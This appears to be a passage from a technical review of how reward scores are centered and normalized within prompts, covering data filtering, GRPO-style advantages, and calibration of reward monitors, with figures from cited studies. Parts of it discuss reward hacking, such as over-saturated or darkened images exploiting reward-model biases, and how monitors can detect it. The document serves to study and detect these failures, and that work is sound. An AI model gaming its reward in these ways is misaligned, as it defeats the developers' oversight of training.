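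Other versions of the test gave similar results. The loss appeared whether the filter kept 10 percent of the answers or 70 percent. Centering on the average of the other three rated answers led to a loss of 0.14 to 0.21 points. The researchers also tried subtracting only a fraction of the average, choosing the best fraction on half of the prompts. The best fraction was zero in eleven of twelve cases and 0.1 in the other. When the researchers used Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 as judges, centering their scores led to losses of 0.10 and 0.22 points, respectively.

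The size of the loss depends on which model writes the extra answers. With six answers from Phi-3.5-mini, the loss ranged from 0.02 to 0.26 points, and for DPA it was too small to distinguish from zero. With six from Qwen3-1.7B, it ranged from 0.11 to 0.36. These figures are for one way of estimating a prompt's average, and a better estimate might make the loss smaller.

The two Skywork models and Tulu-3 are the only models in the table trained on pairwise comparisons. Adding the same constant to all of a prompt's rewards doesn't change their training loss, yet centering hurt them about as much as it hurt the models trained on ratings, or more. Their average rewards for each prompt must therefore contain useful information that the loss did not require the models to learn.

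### Results on other measures of quality

HelpSteer's ratings could make raw scores look better than they are if raters and reward models share a bias towards certain kinds of prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski therefore repeated the comparison on two datasets with more objective measures of quality.

RoSE contains summaries of news articles, each scored by the share of a reference summary's facts that it includes. The researchers used 500 articles with eight summaries each and kept 30 percent of the 4,000 summaries. Centering lowered the share of included facts for five of the six reward models, and the loss was clearly larger than sampling error for four. The largest loss was 0.052 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the sixth model, ArmoRM, the share rose by only 0.003.

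The evidence from IFEval is more consistent, and its automatic checks don't depend on how lenient a rater is. Centering clearly lowered the share of selected answers that passed for every model, by 0.059 to 0.107, or roughly 60 to 100 of the 974 selected answers. The loss is easy to explain at the extremes, because any answer that centering removes from the 218 prompts where all six answers pass is a good one, and any answer it adds from the 54 prompts where none pass is a failure.

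HelpSteer2 comes closest to a counterexample. Its helpfulness ratings hardly differ between prompts, so raw scores contain less real information. Centering each answer's score on that of the only other answer to its prompt lowered the selected answers' average rating by no more than 0.03 for the two Skywork models, but by 0.13 to 0.24 for the other four. A single answer's score is a noisy estimate of a prompt's average, which may explain part of that drop. On HelpSteer, centering on one other answer lowered the average rating by 0.19 to 0.30 points, compared with 0.14 to 0.21 when centering on the average of three.

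On HelpSteer2, centering the scores made filtering better at finding the better answer of a pair, even when it didn't produce a better pool. The share of kept answers with a lower rating than the other answer to the same prompt fell from between 21 and 27 percent with raw scores to between 10 and 18 percent with centered scores.

### Attempts to calibrate the scores

Raw and centered scores are two extremes, and a mixture might beat both. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this by predicting each answer's human rating as

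a + b₁(r − m) + b₂m,

where r is the answer's reward, m is the average reward of the twelve extra answers to the same prompt, and a, b₁ and b₂ are numbers fitted to the ratings. If b₁ and b₂ are equal, the formula ranks answers exactly as the raw reward does. If b₂ is zero, it ranks them by centered reward. The researchers fitted it on half of the HelpSteer prompts and used it to select answers from the other half.

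Compared with selecting by raw scores, the average helpfulness of the selected answers changed by between −0.011 and +0.018 points. Predicting the probability of a rating of at least 2 did no better, nor did adjusting the score using a numerical summary of the prompt's text. The largest single gain was 0.024 points (95 percent interval −0.022 to 0.051). Each fit used only about 189 prompts, so small gains remain possible, but these results don't justify the extra work.

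A filter that used only the prompt average m, ignoring the rated answers, selected answers with an average helpfulness of 3.02 to 3.15, compared with the 2.83 expected by chance. For both Skywork models, it also beat the filter that used only centered scores, so knowing which prompts tend to get good answers was more useful than knowing which answers were better than usual for their prompt.

### Whether a better selection trains a better model

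A filter is useful for training only if it improves the policy, and higher average ratings do not guarantee that. In a preliminary check, the researchers selected 30 percent of a training pool using raw scores, then repeated the selection using centered scores. A little under half of each set appeared in the other. The researchers then used each set to train a language model with 1.7 billion parameters on preferences between answers, once by updating all the weights and once by updating a small add-on.

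When two judge models compared the policy trained on the centered set with the one trained on the raw set, each policy won about half the time, and the 95 percent intervals extended to at most 54 percent. However, every trained policy also won only 50 to 51 percent of comparisons with its starting model. Training had so little visible effect that this test could hardly have detected a difference between the filters. The judges were also unreliable, giving the same verdict on at most 27 percent of prompts when the two answers swapped positions.

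The paper concludes that the check shows neither a difference nor equivalence. The case for raw scores therefore depends on the quality of the selected answers. Nobody has shown that the higher average rating makes up for training on fewer kinds of prompt.

### Training a reward model whose scores are comparable

A developer can also train the reward model to produce scores that are comparable between prompts, instead of correcting them afterwards. The regression loss described earlier does this by penalizing the gap between a prompt's average reward and its average rating. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this penalty by training three versions of the same reward model. The first learned each prompt's correct average rating, the second learned averages shuffled between prompts, and the third had no target for the average.

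They trained each version at two sizes, with five random seeds, on 5,239 HelpSteer prompts with four answers each. They then kept 30 percent of the answers to 1,123 new prompts. Pair accuracy in the table is how often the model gives the higher score to the better of two answers to the same prompt.

| Target for the prompt's average reward | Helpfulness, 0.6 billion parameters | Pair accuracy | Helpfulness, 1.7 billion parameters | Pair accuracy |
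|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct average rating | 3.297 | 73.4% | 3.345 | 75.3% |
| Another prompt's average rating | 3.175 | 73.7% | 3.234 | 74.7% |
| None | 3.202 | 74.2% | 3.226 | 76.1% |
| Random selection | 2.850 | n/a | 2.850 | n/a |

The correct averages gave the best selection at both model sizes and with every seed. For the larger model, they beat having no target by 0.118 points, which increased the gain over random selection by about a third. The shuffled version had the same kind of target and the same range of values but gave poor results. This shows that the benefit comes from knowing which prompts have better answers, since fixing the averages alone did not help.

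The version without a target had the highest pair accuracy at both sizes, so a developer who chose among the three models by pair accuracy would pick the wrong one for a filter. Public benchmarks that measure pair accuracy have the same limitation. Among nine released scorers, the one with the highest accuracy on RewardBench, a standard benchmark, was not the best at selecting HelpSteer answers.

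In a second experiment, the researchers trained models on HelpSteer2's preference pairs and tested them on HelpSteer. The larger model selected answers with an average helpfulness of 3.22 after regression with correct averages and 3.04 after Bradley-Terry training. Its pair accuracy was similar under the two methods, at 68.1 and 66.8 percent respectively.

Two features of these experiments probably favour the regression with correct averages. The researchers chose the training settings for that regression and reused them for the versions with shuffled averages or no target. In the first experiment, the training and test ratings also came from the same dataset. If HelpSteer's raters were more lenient towards some kinds of prompt, a model could learn that leniency and score better on the test as a result. The second experiment has less of this problem because different people rated the two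 datasets.

### WildReward

Ratings on a common scale are expensive, but chatbot users give some feedback for free. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on about 186,000 answers from real conversations. They used a language model to read each user's next message and sort the feedback into four levels: rejecting the answer, correcting an error, continuing with interest and expressing satisfaction. They left out answers with no clear feedback.

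WildReward learns these levels by ordinal regression, which uses their order without assuming that the steps between them are equal. For each answer, the model estimates the probability that its level is above 1, above 2 and above 3, and training penalizes errors in each estimate. The final score is

R = 1 + P(level > 1) + P(level > 2) + P(level > 3).

With probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, the score is 2.7, which is the expected level. The final score therefore counts each step equally, even though the training loss does not. Adding an arbitrary offset to a prompt's scores would raise the loss, as it would in regression on ratings.

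The WildReward paper argues that when scores are comparable across requests, a single threshold can reject bad answers to any of them. A test on 948 new conversations measured how often an answer with positive feedback outscored an answer with negative feedback, usually to a different request. WildReward did clearly better than several reward models trained on preference pairs. But the same automated process produced the feedback labels for training and testing, which gives WildReward an advantage over models not trained on such labels.

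WildReward loses its advantage on HelpSteer, which is a more independent test. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that the answers WildReward selected had an average helpfulness of 3.24, within the range of 3.20 to 3.33 for the six main models. Centering its scores lowered that average by 0.165 points, also within the range for those models. WildReward's training may well make its scores more comparable for the kind of user feedback it learned from, but it did not make WildReward a better filter for helpfulness.

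Absolute labels can also introduce systematic errors. Users sometimes complain when a chatbot rightly refuses a dangerous request, and the WildReward researchers corrected about 572 labels that came from such complaints. When they trained the smaller WildReward model without those corrections, its accuracy on test prompts that call for a refusal fell from 90.4 to 28.5 percent, meaning it usually preferred the wrong answer.

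The 2023 paper on selective rehearsal takes the opposite approach and builds something like centering into the reward model. Its "advantage model" learns how much better an answer is than the policy's expected answer to the same prompt, and its training loss discourages scores far from zero. The researchers introduced it after their ordinary reward model scored programming answers and answers to questions very differently, although they had expected similar distributions. That expectation may be reasonable for some tasks, but the HelpSteer and IFEval results show that equalizing scores across prompts can remove real differences in quality, so developers should first check whether the answers are equally good.

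### Choosing a rule by purpose

If the aim is the best possible pool of outputs, the default should be to keep the top fraction by raw score across all prompts. This method suits a small set of model answers for fine-tuning, where losing a few prompts does little harm. A reward model trained on ratings is a good first choice for the scoring, because its training loss favors average scores that are comparable across prompts.

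The developer should still test this default on their own data by collecting independent ratings for a sample of outputs and comparing the rules, with each rule keeping the same number of outputs. The HelpSteer comparison, with 378 prompts and four ratings each, had a margin of error of roughly 0.06 to 0.10 points, so a much smaller sample would miss most of the losses it found. If centering improves the average rating, the reward differences between prompts are probably hurting the selection more than helping it.

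If the policy has to learn from every prompt, including rare or difficult requests that a pooled filter may drop entirely, each prompt needs its own quota of outputs to keep. The quota should be a maximum, with a separate check that rejects unacceptable outputs, because all of a prompt's outputs may be unacceptable. Where possible, a program or a human reviewer should do this check, since a minimum reward would bring back the global threshold.

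Many training sets need both quality and variety, and setting quotas for groups of prompts is a reasonable compromise. For their rehearsal data, Peng, Song and colleagues grouped prompts by the similarity of their text and kept the highest-scoring outputs in each group. This keeps some outputs for every kind of request, while still ranking outputs from different prompts within a group by score. It works best if the reward model's biases vary mainly between kinds of request and real quality varies mainly between prompts of the same kind.

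## Scaling rewards within each prompt during training

A filter either keeps an output or drops it. Most reinforcement learning methods instead train on every sampled output and give each one a weight, called its advantage. In its simplest form, the policy's update is the average over the sampled outputs of

A × ∇log π(y | x),

where π(y | x) is the policy's probability of producing output y for prompt x, ∇log π(y | x) is the change in the policy's weights that raises this probability fastest, and A is the advantage. A positive advantage makes an output more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

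Most methods compute the advantage as

A = (r − m) / s.

Here r is the reward, and m is the mean reward of either the whole batch or the outputs for the same prompt. The divisor s is the standard deviation of the rewards in either group, or 1.

The table applies five combinations to an invented batch. The four apple images score 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, and the four market square images score 0.38, 0.39, 0.41 and 0.42.

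| Subtract | Divide by | Apple advantages | Market square advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch mean (0.6) | Nothing | 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 | −0.22, −0.21, −0.19, −0.18 |
| Batch mean | Batch standard deviation (0.229) | 0, 0.44, 1.31, 1.74 | −0.96, −0.92, −0.83, −0.78 |
| Prompt mean (0.8 and 0.4) | Nothing | −0.2, −0.1, 0.1, 0.2 | −0.02, −0.01, 0.01, 0.02 |
| Prompt mean | Batch standard deviation after centering (0.112) | −1.78, −0.89, 0.89, 1.78 | −0.18, −0.09, 0.09, 0.18 |
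| Prompt mean | Prompt standard deviation (0.158 and 0.0158) | −1.26, −0.63, 0.63, 1.26 | −1.26, −0.63, 0.63, 1.26 |

The batch standard deviation depends on whether it is computed before or after subtracting each prompt's mean reward, because raw rewards also vary between prompts. If a developer divides by the standard deviation of the raw rewards, a large offset on one prompt shrinks the updates for every prompt in the batch. Subtracting each prompt's mean first avoids this.

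### Why the mean should come from the prompt

When m is the batch mean, even the best market square image has a negative advantage, so its own term in the update makes it less likely. This does no harm on average over many samples, because the choice of m doesn't change the expected update. The probabilities of all outputs for a prompt sum to one, so ∇log π averages to zero over the policy's own outputs, and so does ∇log π times a constant. Centering is therefore safe here, even though it made filters worse by changing how many outputs each prompt contributes.

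In a sample of four images, however, the average of ∇log π is not exactly zero, so it adds noise to the update, and the amount depends on m. The variance of this noise is roughly proportional to the average squared advantage. For the market square, the average squared advantage is 0.04025 with the batch mean, about 160 times the 0.00025 with the prompt mean.

### From stored averages to groups of outputs

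In 2023, Peng and colleagues designed the advantage model described earlier. They worried that the policy would otherwise start to answer questions in the style of code, which their ordinary reward model scored higher. The advantage model scores an answer as

a(x,y) = r(x,y) − e(x),

where e(x) is a learned estimate of the policy's expected reward on the prompt. The full formula also corrects for answers that came from other policies. Besides the usual loss on pairs, training adds a penalty that grows when a preferred answer scores far above 2.5 or a rejected one far below −2.5. For a preferred answer, the penalty is 0.08 at a score of 0 and 2.58 at a score of 5.

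They then trained a language model with each reward using PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, and had GPT-4 compare each trained model's responses with the starting model's. On 1,704 examples that tested whether the model had kept its earlier skills, the model trained on ordinary rewards won 17 percent and lost 29 percent. The model trained with the advantage model won 10 percent and lost 8 percent. Normalizing the ordinary reward with a moving average did not make training stable. The advantage model both centers the scores and limits their spread, so the experiment cannot show which helped.

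The same problem arose in image training with large prompt sets. DDPO, an early reinforcement learning method for image models, kept a running record of each prompt's rewards and scaled them using their mean and standard deviation. Deng, Wang and colleagues, in *PRDP* (2024), note that this worked on about 400 prompts but became unstable on larger sets. They trained DDPO on about 100,000 prompts for 1,000 rounds of 512 prompts, so each prompt came up only about five times. With so few rewards per prompt, DDPO falls back on the mean reward across all 512 prompts in the round.

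To test whether this fallback caused the instability, the researchers went back to 45 prompts, each the name of a common animal. The supplement to *PRDP* reports that DDPO was stable on these prompts with per-prompt normalization and unstable without it. The ablation seems to have removed the prompt mean and standard deviation together, but the noise argument above suggests that the mean mattered more. DDPO also became unstable on this small set without clipping, which limits how far one update can move the policy, so per-prompt normalization was not sufficient by itself.

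PRDP does not need a stored mean. It generates several images for a prompt at the same time and trains the policy to predict the difference in reward between two of them, which cancels any offset they share. Training remained stable on the large prompt set.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has since become the more common solution. It samples a group of outputs for each prompt, often 8 to 24, and normalizes their rewards using only that group's rewards. It doesn't need past rewards for a prompt, so it works even if training never returns to that prompt. Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO applied the method to current image generators in 2025. Newer methods keep the groups but train on noised copies of finished images, which avoids storing every step of generation.

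### How centering removes an intractable constant

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, give another reason to center within prompts. As noted earlier, the ideal policy π* under a KL penalty of strength γ is proportional to π₀e^(r/γ), where π₀ is the starting policy. If Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one, taking logarithms and rearranging gives

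r(x,y) = γ log(π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + γ log Z(x).

Adjusting the policy to satisfy this equation for each image directly would require computing Z(x), which involves a sum over every possible image. Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so subtracting the group's mean from both sides removes it, along with any prompt offset in the reward. For example, if two images have rewards of 0.9 and 0.5 and γ is 0.2, the first image's log ratio should exceed the second's by 0.4 / 0.2 = 2, whatever the value of Z(x).

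Centered Reward Distillation trains the policy so that its centered log ratios, estimated from how well it removes noise from each image, match the centered rewards. On GenEval, which checks the objects, colours and positions in an image, it raised Stable Diffusion 3.5-Medium's score from 0.63 to 0.93. The average HPSv2.1 score, which was not part of the reward, rose from 0.279 to 0.284. When the reward was text accuracy, the competing method DiffusionNFT was more accurate (0.97 versus 0.92), but its HPSv2.1 score fell to 0.196, compared with 0.281 for Centered Reward Distillation.

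Centering probably does not explain that difference, because DiffusionNFT also normalizes rewards within groups. The ablations suggest that controlling drift matters more. When one of the reference models followed the policy too quickly, the images collapsed into plain text on flat backgrounds.

Centered Reward Distillation also divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation before centering them. It removes the constant Z(x) but can still have the problem this division causes.

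### How division amplifies small score gaps

Let σ be the standard deviation of a group's rewards. It is the same for every output in the group, so it moves to the front of the update:

update = (1/σ) × average of (r − prompt mean) × ∇log π(y | x).

Compared with centering alone, group normalization multiplies the apple prompt's update by 1/0.158, or 6.3, and the market square prompt's by 63. The market square's reward gaps are a tenth as large, so the two prompts end up with the same advantages. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) call this an "illusory advantage" when the gaps are too small to mean anything. Their description of the gradient as proportional to 1/σ holds only if the reward gaps stay the same while σ shrinks. In practice, the gaps shrink with σ, and the average squared advantage is always 1. A narrow group therefore gets as large an update as a wide one, but on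 much weaker evidence.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem by splitting each reward into true quality and noise. If true quality has variance v within a group and the noise has variance τ², then noise makes up τ² / (v + τ²) of the variance in the normalized rewards. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, it accounts for about 1 percent of the variance on a prompt where true quality has a standard deviation of 0.1, and 80 percent on a prompt where true quality has a standard deviation of 0.005. Group normalization nevertheless gives both prompts equal weight. *RAGEN-2* (2026), a study of training language models as agents, similarly proves that with a fixed amount of noise, the minimum error in a prompt's normalized update is inversely proportional to the variance of its rewards.

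Random errors partly cancel over thousands of prompts, but a consistent bias adds up. Suppose a reward model gives over-saturated images an extra 0.002. In a group with a standard deviation of 0.1, that bonus becomes 0.02 after normalization, which real differences in quality easily outweigh. In a group with a standard deviation of 0.004, it becomes 0.5. If many groups are that narrow, over-saturation may become the most reliable way for the policy to raise its advantage.

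Dividing the reward by σ also weakens the KL penalty on prompts with a narrow reward range. If σ stays fixed, the division has the same effect on the ideal policy as multiplying the penalty strength by σ. In the example batch, the penalty would be ten times weaker on the market square prompt than on the apple prompt.

### The Pref-GRPO experiments

Wang and colleagues trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev on 5,000 prompts with eight images per prompt. With HPSv2 as the reward, the score kept rising, but image quality collapsed at around step 160 and the pictures became severely over-saturated. With UnifiedReward, another reward model, the images gradually became unnaturally dark. HPSv2 had a narrower score range within groups and its images degraded earlier, which is consistent with the amplification argument. But the two reward models also have different biases, so this comparison is only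 weak evidence for that argument.

Their remedy replaces each image's score with its win rate, the share of the other images in the group that it beats:

w = (number of other images it beats) / (G − 1),

where G is the group size. A model that looks at two images together decides each comparison. The method then applies group normalization to the win rates.

The researchers tested prompt-following on GenEval and on UniGenBench, their own set of 600 prompts. As a control, they computed win rates from the UnifiedReward scores, without a model that compares images directly.

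| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 61.30 | 62.92 |
| HPSv2 score | 58.77 | 59.31 |
| UnifiedReward score | 63.62 | 67.28 |
| Win rates from UnifiedReward scores | 64.32 | 68.13 |
| Win rates from direct comparisons | 69.46 | 70.53 |

Training on direct comparisons between images scored 5.84 points higher on UniGenBench than training on UnifiedReward scores. Converting those scores into win rates raised the result by only 0.70 points, so most of the gain in prompt-following seems to come from the model that compares images. However, the conversion alone substantially reduced the drift towards dark images.

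The wider spread of win rates can't fully explain the improved stability, although Wang and colleagues credit it with much of the improvement. Eight images with different scores always have win rates of 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1, whether the gaps between their scores are 0.1 or 0.0001, so a group with a narrow range of scores gets the same weight as before.

Win rates limit the effect of outliers. If seven images have nearly the same score and one scores far higher, ordinary group normalization gives the outlier an advantage of up to 2.65, while win rates limit it to 1.53. This would help if outliers are often images that exploit the reward model, but the paper does not test this explanation.

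Direct comparisons can also show when the samples in a group don't really differ. If the comparing model chooses at random, the win rates cluster around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.19, compared with 0.33 when its choices are fully consistent. Dividing by the standard deviation removes this difference in spread, so it might work better to subtract the mean win rate without dividing.

The comparisons are practical for small groups. With groups of eight, computing the rewards took 7 seconds per training step, compared with 3 seconds for ordinary scores. With groups of 16, it took 22 seconds instead of 5. Randomly reversing 10 percent of the comparisons lowered the UniGenBench score from 69.46 to 67.92, which is still well above the result of training on UnifiedReward scores.

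### Pass-or-fail rewards

Dividing by the standard deviation σ is much less risky when the reward is 0 or 1. If a share p of a group's answers is correct, centering gives correct answers an advantage of 1 − p and incorrect ones −p. The group's update is then p(1 − p)Δ, where Δ is the average ∇log π of the correct answers minus that of the incorrect ones. Because p(1 − p) is the variance of the rewards, σ², this update equals σ²Δ, and dividing by σ makes it σΔ. As *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) points out, the normalized update still grows with the group's disagreement, so it shrinks as the answers become nearly all right or all wrong.

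*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) notes that with rewards of 0 or 1, a group of up to 16 answers with at least one success and one failure has a standard deviation of at least 0.24. The largest possible value is 0.5, so dividing by the standard deviation can change the relative weight of two such groups by a factor of about two at most, but reward-model scores have no such limit.

*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) argues for dividing by the standard deviation of each prompt's rewards because this adapts the step size to the prompt. This is reasonable for pass-or-fail rewards, whose standard deviation depends only on the success rate. The standard deviation of a reward model's scores also depends on the model's scale and errors, so a small value does not necessarily mean that a larger step is safe.

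Removing the division had little effect in short experiments on mathematics. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model for 80 steps on school mathematics problems. Removing the division and correcting for answer length gave accuracies of 0.529 and 0.544 in two runs, compared with 0.526 for the standard method, a difference no larger than the variation between runs. Li and colleagues also found little effect on competition mathematics.

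*Part I* (2025), a study of training techniques for reasoning models, found that combining the prompt mean with the batch standard deviation gave clearly better accuracy than using the prompt standard deviation. The paper attributes this to smaller gradients, which prevent excessive updates. If that is right, a lower learning rate might give some of the same benefit.

### Comparing the remedies

The table applies the main remedies to the example batch. For the percentile row, the starting model's scores are the same as the batch's.

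| Rule | Advantage of best apple image | Advantage of best market square image | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group normalization | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1 |
| Centering only | 0.20 | 0.02 | 10 |
| Centering, then dividing by the batch standard deviation | 1.78 | 0.18 | 10 |
| Group normalization with a divisor of at least 0.05 | 1.26 | 0.40 | 3.2 |
| Win rates within the group, then centering | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
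| Percentiles against the starting model, then centering | 0.38 | 0.38 | 1 |

Centering without division has the most direct support for language reward models. When Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 chat prompts, removing the division raised its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chatbot benchmark that corrects for answer length, from 48.7 to 52.6 percent. On creative writing prompts from a second benchmark, the win rate rose from 61.1 to 68.1 percent. The change also improved AlpacaEval results with two other rewards that combined quality with diversity, but with one of them the creative writing score fell slightly, from 69.7 to 68.8 percent. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) found that centered rewards, multiplied by a constant of 6, rose faster and peaked higher than normalized ones. This is weaker evidence of better quality, because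 reward hacking can also raise rewards.

Removing the division can fail when training adds several rewards together. *GDPO* (2026) trained a small language model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct format. With group normalization, 76 percent of outputs had the right format. Without the division, the average over five runs was 0 percent, although the accuracy of the calls hardly changed (29.3 versus 30.2 percent). A plausible reason is that groups whose outputs differed only in format produced updates too small to matter. GDPO normalizes each reward separately before adding them, which raised correct format to 81 percent and accuracy to 32.8 percent.

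Image rewards can differ even more in scale, as with the hundredfold difference between ICT and HP noted earlier. Dividing each reward by its standard deviation across the batch before adding them would correct this without giving every prompt equal weight.

Dividing by the batch standard deviation keeps the overall size of the updates steady if the reward scale changes. *SeeUPO* (2026) shows that it also leaves the best policy for its training objective unchanged, because every output has the same divisor. A separate divisor for each prompt breaks the paper's proof that training converges.

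*Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* uses a batch-level divisor for image training and raises the size of each centered reward to a power greater than one. With a power of 1.5, a centered reward one tenth as large gets about one thirty-second of the weight. On FLUX.1 Dev, ordinary group normalization lowered the GenEval score from 0.66 to 0.54, while the new method raised it to 0.67. On long prompts from another benchmark, the new method scored 68.3, above group normalization's 65.7 but below the 69.2 of the model before post-training. The main comparisons change the divisor and the power together, so they don't show how much the batch-level divisor contributes.

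A floor on the divisor limits the amplification while keeping some of the adjustment for each prompt. Many implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation, as *Ultra-Fast Language Generation via Discrete Diffusion Divergence Instruct* (2025) does for numerical stability. A constant of 0.000001 prevents division by zero but barely changes the divisor for a group with a standard deviation of 0.001. To suppress noise, the floor has to be about as large as the score gaps between outputs that people consider equally good. A developer can estimate these gaps by having people pick out such pairs and comparing their scores.

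Percentile scaling compares each output's reward during training with a fixed record of the starting model's rewards for the same prompt. An output that scores at least as high as 15 of the starting model's 20 outputs gets a reward of 0.75. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) uses this kind of transformation to make Z(x) computable. The starting model's percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on every prompt, so Z(x) is γ(e^(1/γ) − 1) for all of them, or 1.72 when γ = 1.

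Percentiles also remove any incentive to push a score far beyond the starting model's range, since the reward cannot exceed 1. But once all of a prompt's outputs beat every stored score, they all get the same reward and the policy stops learning from them. Percentiles do not solve the problem of narrow groups, because they stretch tiny gaps in the starting model's scores across the full range from 0 to 1.

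Developers can check whether the choice of divisor matters before running a full comparison by measuring how much the standard deviation of rewards varies between groups. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* measured this during training on simulated control tasks. In two settings, the 95th percentile of the standard deviations was at most about three times the 5th, and dividing by them changed the average score by no more than 0.003. Division did worse in a short version of a pendulum task. The paper's explanation is that dividing gives starting positions whose rewards barely vary as much weight as the others.

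For a single reward model, the best default is to subtract each group's mean reward and divide by one value for the whole batch, particularly if rewards in many groups vary by no more than the reward model's errors. Subtracting the mean sets every group's average advantage to zero whichever divisor a developer chooses, so developers cannot use advantages to detect reward hacking that raises all of a group's scores together.

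## Calibrating a reward monitor for each prompt

A reward monitor scores samples from the policy at regular points in training and raises an alarm when the scores look abnormal. It has to use the rewards themselves rather than the advantages, so a single alarm level protects some prompts far better than others.

### How a global alarm fails

Suppose rewards have an overall mean of 0, a total variance of 1 and a between-prompt share of 0.5, and that variation both between and within prompts follows a bell curve. The prompts' average rewards and the rewards within each prompt then both have a standard deviation of 0.71. A developer sets the alarm at 3, which is three pooled standard deviations above the mean. The table shows how often it fires on normal outputs and after a hack that raises every output's reward by two within-prompt standard deviations.

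| Prompt's normal average | Alarms on normal outputs | Alarms after the hack |
|---|---|---|
| Two between-prompt standard deviations high | 1.2% | 40% |
| Typical | 0.001% | 1.2% |
| Two between-prompt standard deviations low | Practically none | 0.001% |

Across all prompts, 0.135 percent of normal outputs trigger the alarm, as the developer intended. But about 96 percent of these false alarms come from the 16 percent of prompts whose average rewards are more than one standard deviation above the typical prompt's. On low-scoring prompts, the alarm almost never fires, even after the hack.

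Monitoring the average reward of each batch has a different problem, because the average also depends on the mix of prompts. Say apple images average 0.8 and market square images 0.4. A batch with 500 of each averages 0.60, and a batch with 700 apples and 300 market squares averages 0.68, even though neither kind of image has changed. If scores within each prompt have a standard deviation of 0.1, chance would typically move the average of 1,000 images by only 0.003, so the rise of 0.08 would look far too large to be chance. A shift toward market squares can hide a real problem. With 300 apples and 700 market squares the average is 0.52, and a hack that adds 0.08 to every score brings it back to 0.60.

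Medical statisticians met this problem when they monitored surgeons. *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts* (Steiner, Cook and colleagues, 2000) studied 6,994 heart operations at one British centre, where 6.6 percent of patients died within 30 days. Trainee surgeons operated on the straightforward cases, and if serious difficulties arose, a senior surgeon took over and the case went on that surgeon's record. Only 2.5 percent of the trainees' patients died, so a chart of raw deaths made the trainees look much better than their colleagues. The study's risk model also gave the lowest-risk patients a 2.5 percent chance of dying.

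Drawing new prompts at random for every check avoids a systematic change in the mix of prompts, but it adds noise. If differences between prompts account for half of the reward variance and each prompt gets eight outputs, the average reward over a random set of prompts has three times the standard deviation from check to check of the average over a fixed set.

### The procedure in order

A monitor calibrated for each prompt takes five steps.

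1. Choose a panel of prompts and keep it fixed. It should cover every kind of prompt in the training data, including rare ones. Adding some prompts that the policy never trains on shows whether a change is confined to the trained ones.
2. Build a frozen baseline. Sample outputs for each panel prompt from the policy as it was before training, score them and store every score.
3. Choose a statistic that compares new outputs with the baseline for the same prompt.
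4. Set the alarm level from the number of false alarms that the reviewers can handle, allowing for errors in the baseline and for the number of prompts.
5. Repeat the measurement on a schedule, and whenever the reward model or the sampling settings change.

Subtracting a prompt's baseline discards information about how good its outputs were to begin with. Losing this information made filters worse, but a monitor only has to detect change. However, it will not flag a prompt whose outputs were already poor, or already exploited the reward model, when the developer built the baseline.

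### Why the baseline has to stay frozen

Suppose four outputs for a prompt scored 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6 before training, and four new ones score 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9. Relative to their own group's average, both sets score −0.1, 0, 0 and 0.1. Scores measured against the current policy's average therefore show no change, while scores measured against the frozen average of 0.5 show a rise of 0.3.

A moving average only delays the problem. Suppose that at each step the reward rises by 0.001 and the baseline moves a tenth of the way towards the latest reward. The gap between the reward and the baseline settles at 0.01. An alarm set to fire at a gap of 0.05 never does, even after 300 steps have raised the reward by 0.3. Steiner and colleagues make the same criticism of an earlier surgical chart, which could miss small, gradual changes because it kept updating its estimate of acceptable performance.

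They also explain why their risk score leaves out some relevant facts about patients, such as how difficult the coronary arteries are to operate on. Surgeons judge that difficulty themselves, so a surgeon who exaggerated it would always seem to do better than predicted. Likewise, the baseline should exclude anything that training can influence.

In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used a frozen baseline of this kind for training. They sampled several answers to each prompt from the starting model, scored them once, and subtracted their average from every later reward for that prompt. In four comparisons with ordinary PPO, judged by GPT-4 and humans, the resulting policy's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 6 to 28 percentage points. Those results concern the quality of the trained policy, but a monitor needs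 the same stored scores.

As with the variance measurements, the baseline should come from the policy's own starting model, because another model's scores are a poor substitute.

### Choosing a statistic

The standardized score of an output is

z = (r − m) / s,

where r is its reward, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the prompt's frozen baseline. It puts all prompts, and all reward models, on one scale. Ba and colleagues trained an image model on CLIP alone and followed four rewards, which shows how much the scale matters. The last column below divides each change by the within-prompt standard deviations from their three-prompt table. Those come from another run in which hacking had already occurred, so the results are only rough.

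| Reward | Change by step 400 | Change in within-prompt standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | +7.3% | +0.5 to +0.7 |
| ICT | +6.2% | +0.5 to +0.8 |
| HPS | −2.8% | −0.7 to −1.0 |
| HP | −4.4% | −38 to −68 |

HP's fall is smaller than CLIP's rise in percentage terms, but on the standardized scale it is much larger than any other change. A monitor that tracked only CLIP would have shown a modest improvement, so it helps to also track rewards that training does not use, and to set alarms for both falls and rises.

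The same figures show the weakness of standardized scores. With a spread as narrow as HP's, a change of 0.002 would be two to four standard deviations, even if no one could see the difference in the outputs. A floor on s, set from pairs of outputs that people consider equally good, keeps such small changes from producing large scores, both in a monitor and in training.

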